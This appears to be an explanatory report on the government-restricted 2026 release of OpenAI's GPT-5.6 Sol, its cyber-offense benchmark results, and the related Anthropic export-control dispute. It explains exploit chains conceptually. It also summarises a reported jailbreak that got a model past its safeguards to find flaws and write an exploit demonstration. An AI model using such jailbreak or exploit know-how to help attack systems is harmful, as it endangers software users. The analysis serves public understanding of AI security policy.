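# The hacking capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and the US government's request to delay its release

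## The model, the terms and the situation in Washington in June 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol is an AI model from OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. It writes and runs code, works through long tasks with little supervision, and finds software flaws well enough that the US government became involved in its release. On Wednesday 24 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. On Friday 26 June, OpenAI opened the model only to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited access at the government's request and expected a wider release within weeks. It began opening the model to the public on 9 July, in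 ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026). This report calls the restricted release of 26 June the preview and the public release of 9 July the launch. OpenAI published a safety report, or system card, with each release, and this report calls them the preview card and the launch card.

OpenAI held back Sol together with two smaller models, Terra and Luna. Terra, the middle model, costs half as much as OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI describes the two as comparable in performance. Luna is the smallest. A million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word) cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna. Sol also has a "max" setting, which gives it more time to reason, and an "ultra" mode, in which several copies divide up a job. Sol's performance on a hard security task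 therefore depends partly on how much computing the user pays for.

### How an attack on software is built

Suppose a bookkeeper at an accounting firm opens a web page that an attacker controls. The page contains a picture, and the start of the picture file lists 1,000 colour values, so the browser sets aside exactly enough memory for that many. The attacker has actually put 5,000 values in the file, and the browser copies them all in without counting them. The extra values overwrite whatever was next in memory. The browser's failure to count the values is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use. By itself it does little harm, because most likely the browser crashes and the bookkeeper opens it again.

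To get further, the attacker has to control what the surplus data overwrites. By arranging what sits beside the picture in memory, the attacker can make the surplus overwrite one chosen thing, such as the recorded length of a list that the page's own script uses. If a list of ten items is now recorded as having ten billion, the script can read and change memory far outside the list. This ability is an *exploit primitive*, a building block for the rest of the attack. OpenAI's launch card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), names three kinds: disclosure (reading what should be hidden), mutation (changing it) and control-flow corruption (redirecting which instructions the program runs next).

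The attacker can use these primitives to make the browser run instructions they choose. An *exploit* is working code that does this, or any sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden. But a modern browser runs each page inside a sandbox, a walled-off compartment with no access to the user's files. Escaping it takes a second vulnerability with its own exploit, and full control of the laptop may take a third, in the operating system. A *full-chain exploit* is the complete series, from the picture to control of the machine. Every exploit in the series has to work, in order, on the exact software versions the bookkeeper has installed, so an attacker who has found many crashes, or even a few good primitives, may still be far from a usable attack.

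An attacker who breaks into a bookkeeper's laptop usually wants to reach other machines. The attacker looks for saved passwords, logs in to the file server as the bookkeeper, finds an administrator's password there and uses it to reach the payroll and the backups. Security workers call this lateral movement. It may need no further software flaw, only stolen passwords and careless settings. In one simulated network that OpenAI used to test GPT-5.5, a failed print job stuck in one machine's queue contained the information needed to reach the next machine.

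If the browser's maker does not know about the missing count, the vulnerability is a *zero-day*, and no fix exists. If the maker learned of it and issued an update in May, but the accountants have still not installed it in June, the vulnerability is an *N-day*, where N is the number of days since the flaw became known. N-days are easier to attack because attackers can use the fix to find the mistake in the code. They are also common wherever people update slowly.

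A *hardened target* is a system built and configured to resist attack. The standard example is a current web browser, with its sandbox and frequent updates. For a whole network, the term also implies defences and monitoring that can disrupt an intruder once somebody notices, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists as missing from the company's own simulated networks. On that reading, an accounting firm may have a hardened browser and still not be a hardened target if nobody there looks at the logs.

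### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI rates its models against its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs (training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop misuse), and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. The policy has two levels for cybersecurity.

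| Level | A model reaches it if | OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Two routes count: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating both the finding and the exploiting of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | security controls at a High standard; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company |
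| Critical | equipped with tools and without human help, it finds and builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or it plans and completes new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal" | a halt to further development until OpenAI has worked out safeguards and security controls fit for this level |

A High rating therefore puts conditions on a model's release, while a Critical rating stops its development. OpenAI says a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones.

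The line between High and Critical is less sharp than the table suggests. In a post on strengthening cyber resilience, OpenAI explained High as the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. A model that can develop such exploits would reach Critical only if it could do so across many critical systems, at every level of severity, and without human involvement. A rating below Critical therefore rules out a model that can break into nearly anything on its own, but it puts little limit on the damage a skilled attacker could do with the model's help.

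OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High for cybersecurity, which is below Critical. At least three earlier OpenAI models had also been rated High. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had the rating on 5 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) quoted Altman calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on 5 March, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose model with High-level cyber protections. GPT-5.5 came next.

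The first of those ratings was also more tentative than Altman's phrase. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. The model had passed all three of the company's warning tests (hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and simulated networks), but OpenAI regarded this as necessary for High, not sufficient. It applied the safeguards because it could not rule out High. OpenAI was more definite in the launch card, where it wrote that Terra and Luna, the weaker models, "do reach our High threshold".

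GPT-5.5 had the same label as Sol, so the label alone cannot explain why the government stepped in when it did. OpenAI's own position changed only later. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra, and confirmed that it had assessed Sol at High. The government stepped in partly because Sol was a stronger model within the same level, and partly because of what had happened in Washington since April.

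### Why Washington was alert

On 7 April Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three cases. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third, which came closest to the full chain described above, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete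 control of the machine. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first.

The count of thousands comes from Anthropic, which had a product to sell. The three flaws are better established because the software's maintainers have fixed them. The announcement had a large effect in Washington regardless, and ABC News reported that officials' concern had grown ever since. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had arrived in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had alarmed people but conceded there was some truth in it.

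The formal response was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. Much of it concerns defence, including a clearinghouse through which government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3, the part that bears on Sol, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret set of tests of models' hacking skill and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would designate a model that scored above a set threshold on the tests a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

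Those 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The wording implies that the government gets the model first, then selected partners, and presumably the public last. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may last. Tech Policy Press compared the order with an earlier draft from May and found that the draft had allowed the government 90 days. Under both versions, the section cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing of new models.

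When the preview of Sol began, the order was 24 days old, the framework was unfinished, and there was no public threshold to measure Sol against. OpenAI nonetheless tied the preview to the order, describing the preview as a short-term step while the company and the administration worked out a repeatable process. The arrangement looks like the order's middle stage, put into practice before anyone had written its rules.

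By then the government had also shown that it could act without the framework. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive work. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

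A report from researchers at Amazon had set this off. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, according to the administration, Amazon raised the concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic responded that, in its tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

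Anthropic is not neutral on this, but it has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that he saw no risk beyond those that other public models pose. The government has not published its own technical case. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the government's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries but applied to all foreign nationals, and that it did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay also doubts that letting someone type questions to a model counts as an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and had not needed to.

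Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk, after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what Fable 5 could do, but strong evidence of what the administration was prepared to do. Ten days after an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. The order's disclaimer did not prevent this because it covers only its own section. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) repeats a remark by Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Anthropic's tests also found that OpenAI's existing models could do what the Amazon report described. If that behaviour was enough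 to justify the letter of 12 June, those models were open to the same treatment.

The withdrawal ended in stages. On 26 June, the day the preview of Sol began, Lutnick signed a second letter that restored Mythos 5 for named organisations but kept Fable 5 restricted. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it was withdrawn. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. For the last few days of June, only customers approved by the administration had been able to use the newest models of both companies.

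## What officials asked for and the reasons they gave

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the request to hold Sol back became public, including at meetings Altman had at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had previously given the government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing, as Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described the request to limit the GPT-5.6 launch as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

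### From the request to the launch

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for it. The Information first reported this, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said Altman thought this approach was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible.

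Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on the same day. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Nobody has reported whether they spoke before or after the staff session, so it is unclear whether Lutnick helped make the request or was following up on one the White House had already made.

Altman told his staff in a memo on Thursday 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. He also wrote that OpenAI had told officials this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. The Information obtained the memo, and the other outlets that printed these phrases took them from its report, so their articles are not independent evidence of what the memo said.

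Two White House offices made the request: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. This detail is slightly better supported because two outlets reported it. According to Babu's report for Reuters, The Information said the request came out of conversations with the two offices, and Axios named the same offices, citing its own source. Both accounts rely on people who were not speaking for the government. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* noted at the time that no official statement supported them and that OpenAI had not published the terms.

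OpenAI confirmed the request publicly on Friday 26 June, when the preview began. Partners could use the models through Codex and OpenAI's programming interface, and Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, listed Amazon's Bedrock platform as another route. OpenAI did not name any of the roughly 20 customers. Its executives told reporters they planned to add more the following week, including some international partners, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

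OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release, but Axios reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the number to about 20. Altman announced the limited preview on social media as "bad news" and said it was happening "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI said that officials knew it intended to launch widely very soon, and that they supported the plan unless the extra testing raised concerns.

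The preview ended on Tuesday 7 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval after more meetings and tests, and late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing the same unnamed source, identifies the tester as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for evaluating AI models. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

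On launch day, 9 July, Altman told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with top officials, including Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The launch came 13 days after the preview began, close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for in his memo.

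### Approval or feedback

OpenAI gave different descriptions of how it chose the 20 customers. Altman wrote to his staff that the government was approving each one. A day later, OpenAI's public post called them trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI had merely told officials who they were. At a briefing that same Friday, executives said the company had sent the government a list of names and received feedback on it. They said they could not share how the White House made its decisions.

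These accounts are compatible if OpenAI treated the feedback as binding. If it submitted a list of customers and withheld the model from any that officials objected to, it accepted government approval of each customer, even if no law required it to. Finding a customer that officials rejected and checking whether OpenAI excluded it would settle the matter. Nobody has reported such a case, and outsiders cannot look for one without the customers' names.

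Altman's memo probably shows better than the public post how the process felt inside the company. He was telling employees what to expect, while the post also had to be acceptable to an administration that had just disclaimed mandatory licensing. Altman had some reason to attribute the decision to the government, since a delay is easier to explain to staff when someone else has imposed it. But the executives' account of lists and feedback supports the memo more than the mildest reading of the post.

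The same disagreement returned in July, when a White House official, whom Axios did not name, disputed the words "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June executive order and described all testing and meetings as voluntary. But the phrase came from OpenAI as well as an anonymous source. According to Smillie, the company said it had received a green light from US government leadership.

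Both sides can be right, because no law required OpenAI to have permission, but it still waited for something it regarded as permission. The official's statement is harder to reconcile with what happened in June. If the scope of the release was entirely OpenAI's decision, then OpenAI chose to cancel an open launch it had planned. The company's post that day included some caution of its own about the model, but Altman attributed the change of plan to the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan reported that the company described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

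### What the government said on the record

On the day the preview began, a White House official told CNN, in a report that Hiru News republished, that the administration was continuing to work with AI companies on "the challenges of scaling this technology". The one-sentence comment did not mention Sol's abilities or why the government wanted a delay. The July statement dealt with the legal position and also gave no reason.

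No named official appears to have explained the request in public, whether from the Cyber Director's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy or the Commerce Department. The names of the cabinet members involved come from Altman, who identified Lutnick and Bessent in his CNBC interview, and from Axios, which had reported the earlier conversation with Lutnick.

CAISI does not appear to have published any test of Sol either, although it released a 21-page report on a Chinese model on 8 July, the day before Sol's launch. That report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers the model's general ability, its skill at cyberattacks and the strength of its safeguards. A similar report on Sol would have let outsiders judge whether the delay had a technical basis.

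The silence may have innocent explanations. Testing an unreleased American product may involve trade secrets, and the executive order calls for its tests of hacking skill to be secret. CAISI was also in a weak position. In the week that Anthropic released Fable 5, Gizmodo reported on a White House directive that had curbed the unit. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, compared with the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates it would need for the work the administration has assigned it. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", but he said this on the day his product went on sale, and he would need the same officials' goodwill for his next product.

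Nobody outside the talks can therefore say whether CAISI found a problem in Sol or, if it did, whether the "many changes" fixed it.

### Why Sol and not GPT-5.5

Sol had the same High rating as GPT-5.5, so the rating does not explain why officials asked for a delay. Most of the reasons that reporters gave came from unnamed sources.

| Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 has "Mythos-like" capability, and officials want to be sure that models of this strength have adequate safeguards | an unnamed source, to Axios |
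| OpenAI and the administration both regard the model as "on par" with Mythos | an unnamed source, to CNN, republished by Hiru News |
| The administration is still building its system for testing new models | an unnamed source, to Axios; OpenAI also linked the preview to the unfinished framework |
| The government wants to keep these abilities from criminals and hostile states | Roytburg and Nolan, in their own words |

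The central claim is the comparison with Mythos, and the support for it is thin. Axios's source made the comparison to rebut the idea that the administration was "suddenly taking a heavier hand". CNN's source may be the same person. Neither source said which tests the comparison came from, or whether it referred to Mythos Preview or the newer Mythos 5. Quartz reported it as a comparison with Mythos 5, which is a stronger claim than either source made.

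OpenAI publicly made a narrower claim, that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test, ExploitBench, while using about a third as many tokens. In the same post, it argued that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI had a commercial incentive to present Sol as equal to its rival's best model, but it also needed permission to sell Sol and so did not want it to look dangerous. Roytburg and Nolan judged that Sol seemed to lag slightly behind Mythos 5.

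The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned the term in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. He distinguished what only Mythos could do from the ability to reproduce any one of its findings, and he expected people to confuse the two. Many models might rediscover a particular flaw when pointed at the right code, but far fewer could search a large program unaided, find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits. Before the preview, he guessed that GPT-5.6 would be good but "not be that Mythos-like".

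If "Mythos-like" only means belonging to the small group of models that are strongest on cyber tasks, it also describes GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold freely. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had already ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that recent gains were not confined to one family of models. The term can distinguish Sol from GPT-5.5 only if it means something more demanding, such as building exploits against hardened targets.

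The scope of the restriction also fits the claim badly. The preview covered Terra and Luna as well as Sol, and OpenAI describes Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which customers could still buy. Holding back Terra therefore kept almost no new ability from attackers, though it did keep the price of GPT-5.5's level of ability from falling by half. No report explains why the restriction covered all three models. Officials may have thought of GPT-5.6 as one product, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch the three together.

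The unfinished framework explains some of what the capability claim does not. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before Trump signed the executive order, when there was no agreed stage at which the government would ask for anything. By late June the order had been signed but still lacked tests and thresholds, and Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant agency to have looked at the model. That would explain why officials used an improvised list of customers, and why they treated Sol differently from GPT-5.5 even if the gap between the two models was modest.

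But the lack of rules affected every developer. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* notes that Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week of Sol's launch, and it mentions no government request to either. A day later Axios wrote that other companies were "poised to face the same process", which implies that they had not yet faced it. Officials must have singled out OpenAI's model based on some judgement about its capability, even if they had no written standard for making that judgement.

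The government's dispute with Anthropic could have influenced the request. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market two weeks earlier, and that action would have looked like a vendetta if OpenAI had then launched a comparable model freely. Mowshowitz and Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher he quotes, both took the request as evidence that the government had not simply been targeting Anthropic. That inference is reasonable, but a government that wanted to appear even-handed would have made the same request.

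The other explanation is pressure. OpenAI had just seen its competitor Anthropic lose its two best products on a Friday evening. This helps explain why OpenAI agreed to the request, but not why officials made it. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so its cooperation did not begin out of fear of the same treatment. The White House made the request to OpenAI, while the Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic, and CNN reported confusion among AI companies about which agency was in charge.

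Concern about foreign states is a plausible motive, but it is poorly documented. Reuters wrote that officials wanted early access to models to identify threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, mentioned the armed forces and intelligence services of Russia and China. Neither quoted an official about foreign states. OpenAI also planned to add international partners within a week, which suggests that officials were not applying the ban on all foreign nationals that they had imposed on Anthropic.

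The most likely account combines these explanations. Officials believed that Sol was close to Mythos in ability, but they have not shown their evidence. They had no finished procedure for such a model, so they made one up, and the treatment of Anthropic made it risky for OpenAI to refuse. Tests of the model can check only whether officials were right about Sol's ability.

### Objections to the request

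OpenAI complied but argued in its post that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses and "cyber defenders". Defenders matter most for a policy about security. If Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, each week of delay hurts defenders more than attackers.

The argument is limited because a staged release can put defenders first, as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview did in April. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 20 customers in OpenAI's preview included the defenders who most needed the model. OpenAI also wrote that it was pairing Sol with stronger safeguards "and a phased release" because the advance was large and tests could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. That explanation fits poorly with Altman's statement that the company had planned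 an open launch. By 9 July he was calling the talks "a very productive process" and said that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

Some of Trump's own allies raised a different objection, concerning China. Sacks wrote that the United States would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that AI had advanced quickly because companies kept overtaking each other. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), which collected these reactions, also reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems as good as the best American models at cybersecurity. If so, holding back Sol would do little to keep such capabilities from attackers.

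CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 supports the opposite conclusion. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with freely downloadable weights when it came out in June. The report found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, in February, and two months before Mythos Preview. CAISI is part of the government whose policy was in dispute, but unlike the officials who made the request, it published its assessment.

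Mowshowitz estimated that the overall American lead was roughly nine months and that a two-month wait before each release would still leave seven. He also noted that restricting release does not slow development, since OpenAI could keep building its next model in the meantime. By that reasoning, a thirteen-day delay does little harm to the lead. The harm would grow if every future model had to wait, or if the waits got longer.

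Dean Ball had worked in the Trump White House, where he was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the preview began, he argued that the executive order had set up a licensing system that was voluntary in name but compulsory in practice, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. He wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought even the administration did not know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the wide release of a model that matched Mythos.

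Ball had an interest in the matter, having announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a team at OpenAI to shape its policy on advanced AI. The version of his post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, opens with a notice that nothing in it is OpenAI's view. But he had made much the same charge before, when the White House intervened over Anthropic's deployment of Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes him calling that "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". His new job does not explain his opinion, since he held it when the company under pressure was Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

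The White House's reply, as its official put it in July, is that permission is neither required nor granted. Ball's claim was about practice, though, and the official may well be right about the law. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner disputes the official's argument, saying that the export controls on Anthropic acted as an implicit threat to every later developer, and that a programme is voluntary only in name once companies have seen what happens to those who resist. His think tank opposes the administration on most things, while Ball helped to write its AI policy, so shared loyalty does not explain their agreement.

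Conner allows that a government may need to stop a dangerous model and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of any check. He points out that without published rules, a president could delay one company's model but not a competitor's, or let only one political party have a new model before an election. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so Ball's complaint about unknown requirements still applied after the preview ended.

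A defender of the request could say that no better procedure was available in June, and some critics came close to saying so. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that "given where things are, this is the right thing" for both the companies and the government, but that the country should never have reached that point. Publishing exact standards also carries a risk. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that companies could try to game the benchmarks that regulators rely on. That is a reason to keep test questions secret, but it does not justify hiding who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal.

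Alex Stamos's criticism, which often appears beside these objections, was about the government's action on Anthropic's Fable 5, not Sol. In the week of the preview, he told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government action that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. His evidence was the analysis of Amazon's research, which he had checked for risks beyond those of other public models. ABC News printed the remark in its report on Sol, so it is easy to misread as a comment about Sol.

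His verdict cannot be applied to Sol, because the government has never released a finding about the model that anyone could check, and the reported case for the request depended on the model's overall strength, not on one jailbreak. But his method of asking what an attacker could do with the new model that the models already on sale would not allow is still useful. On 26 June the comparison was with GPT-5.5 and its equals, because Fable 5 was off the market. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and some people who had tried both models told Axios that Fable 5 had greater raw intelligence than Sol. For the last eight days of the preview, then, the argument for holding Sol back depended less on raw ability and more on whether OpenAI's safeguards were as good as Anthropic's.

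## Tests on set puzzles and known software flaws

Giving Sol and Mythos Preview the same hacking tasks is one way to check whether they were close in ability. OpenAI, UK AISI and Irregular, a lab that tests AI models for offensive security skills, all ran Sol on tasks that earlier models had attempted. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives exact scores for most of OpenAI's own tests, and the launch card gives UK AISI's. OpenAI reduced its safeguards for the tests, so the scores measure what the model can do, which is more than an ordinary customer would get from it.

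| Test | What the model has to do | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag set | solve hacking puzzles | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| UK AISI's expert puzzles | solve hacking puzzles | 95.0% ± 9.8 | 85.0% ± 11.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | find a flaw in a browser component and trigger it | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | build as much of an exploit as possible from a known flaw | 73.5% | 47.9% |
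| ExploitGym (two-hour limit) | build a complete exploit from a known flaw | 24.9% | 15.1% |

### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, on a system with a weakness. The solver has to find the weakness and use it to read the flag. For instance, a web shop might let visitors look up an order by its number, and a carefully malformed number might make the database return the administrator's password.

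OpenAI's set has 63 public puzzles on web applications, cryptography, taking programs apart to see how they work, and attacking programs while they run. The model gets a Linux machine with common attack tools. OpenAI's models had solved most of an older set, so OpenAI built this one from puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Five months after that model came out, Sol scored 96.7%, the equivalent of about 61 puzzles, and the smaller Luna scored 85.2%.

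The set is now too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. GPT-5.5 had already scored 88.1%, so no successor could beat it by more than 12 points. The puzzles are also public, and Sol's training data may have included written solutions to some of them.

UK AISI has its own suite of 95 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. On the expert level, Sol scored ten points higher than GPT-5.5, but chance could explain the lead because the error ranges overlap so much (85% to 100% for Sol and 73% to 97% for GPT-5.5).

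Sol's 95.0% is also not comparable with the 68.6% that Mythos Preview scored on the institute's expert puzzles in the spring. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% at that time, almost 14 points below its score in the launch card. Either the institute changed its test or OpenAI supplied a different version of GPT-5.5, and the resulting difference in scores is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

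Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found almost no difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 on its 22 Atomic Challenges, which are short tasks with a single objective. Both models solved every challenge at least once. Sol averaged 98% on simulated network attacks, against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 91% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 92%. Only the third group, avoiding detection by security tools, left much room for improvement. Sol scored 56% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 54%.

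### Finding a flaw that is known to exist

CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with real, publicly catalogued flaws. OpenAI had trouble moving the test to its own systems and ran only 34 of the applications. It gave the model a general description of the goal but not the source code or a description of the flaw, so the model had to probe each application as a remote attacker would. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an attempt succeeds if it achieves any of eight results, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges.

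OpenAI's security experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, and the company uses the test mainly to measure consistency. Consistency matters because defenders may notice an attacker who needs hundreds of tries. OpenAI runs each task three times and averages the results, so a model gets no extra credit for one lucky success. The company published the results as a chart and described the GPT-5.6 models as only slightly better than earlier generations.

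SEC-bench Pro is much harder. OpenAI used the May 2026 version, which covers 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run JavaScript programs from web pages in Chrome and Firefox. For example, if V8 keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, the model is told which parts of the source code to search, that the flaw is of this type, and what kind of error it should cause. It does not get the bug report, the fix or an example that triggers the flaw. It has to find the mistake in the code and write a JavaScript file that triggers it.

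The grader runs that file on the flawed engine, on a version with the fix, and on the latest version. A language model then decides whether the crash came from the intended flaw. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 99% of the solutions the model accepted were correct. A simpler rule, requiring a crash before the fix and none after it, would have rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions.

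Sol solved 71.2% of the problems in this set in single attempts and 74.3% in "ultra" mode with four copies. GPT-5.5 solved 45.8%. The V8 flaws in the set were serious enough to earn the people who reported them about $1.5 million in bounties, but a solution only has to crash the engine, not exploit it.

Terra scored 57.7% here and also beat GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's puzzles and on ExploitBench. By holding Terra back, OpenAI therefore kept somewhat more hacking capability from attackers than it implied by calling the two models comparable.

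### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

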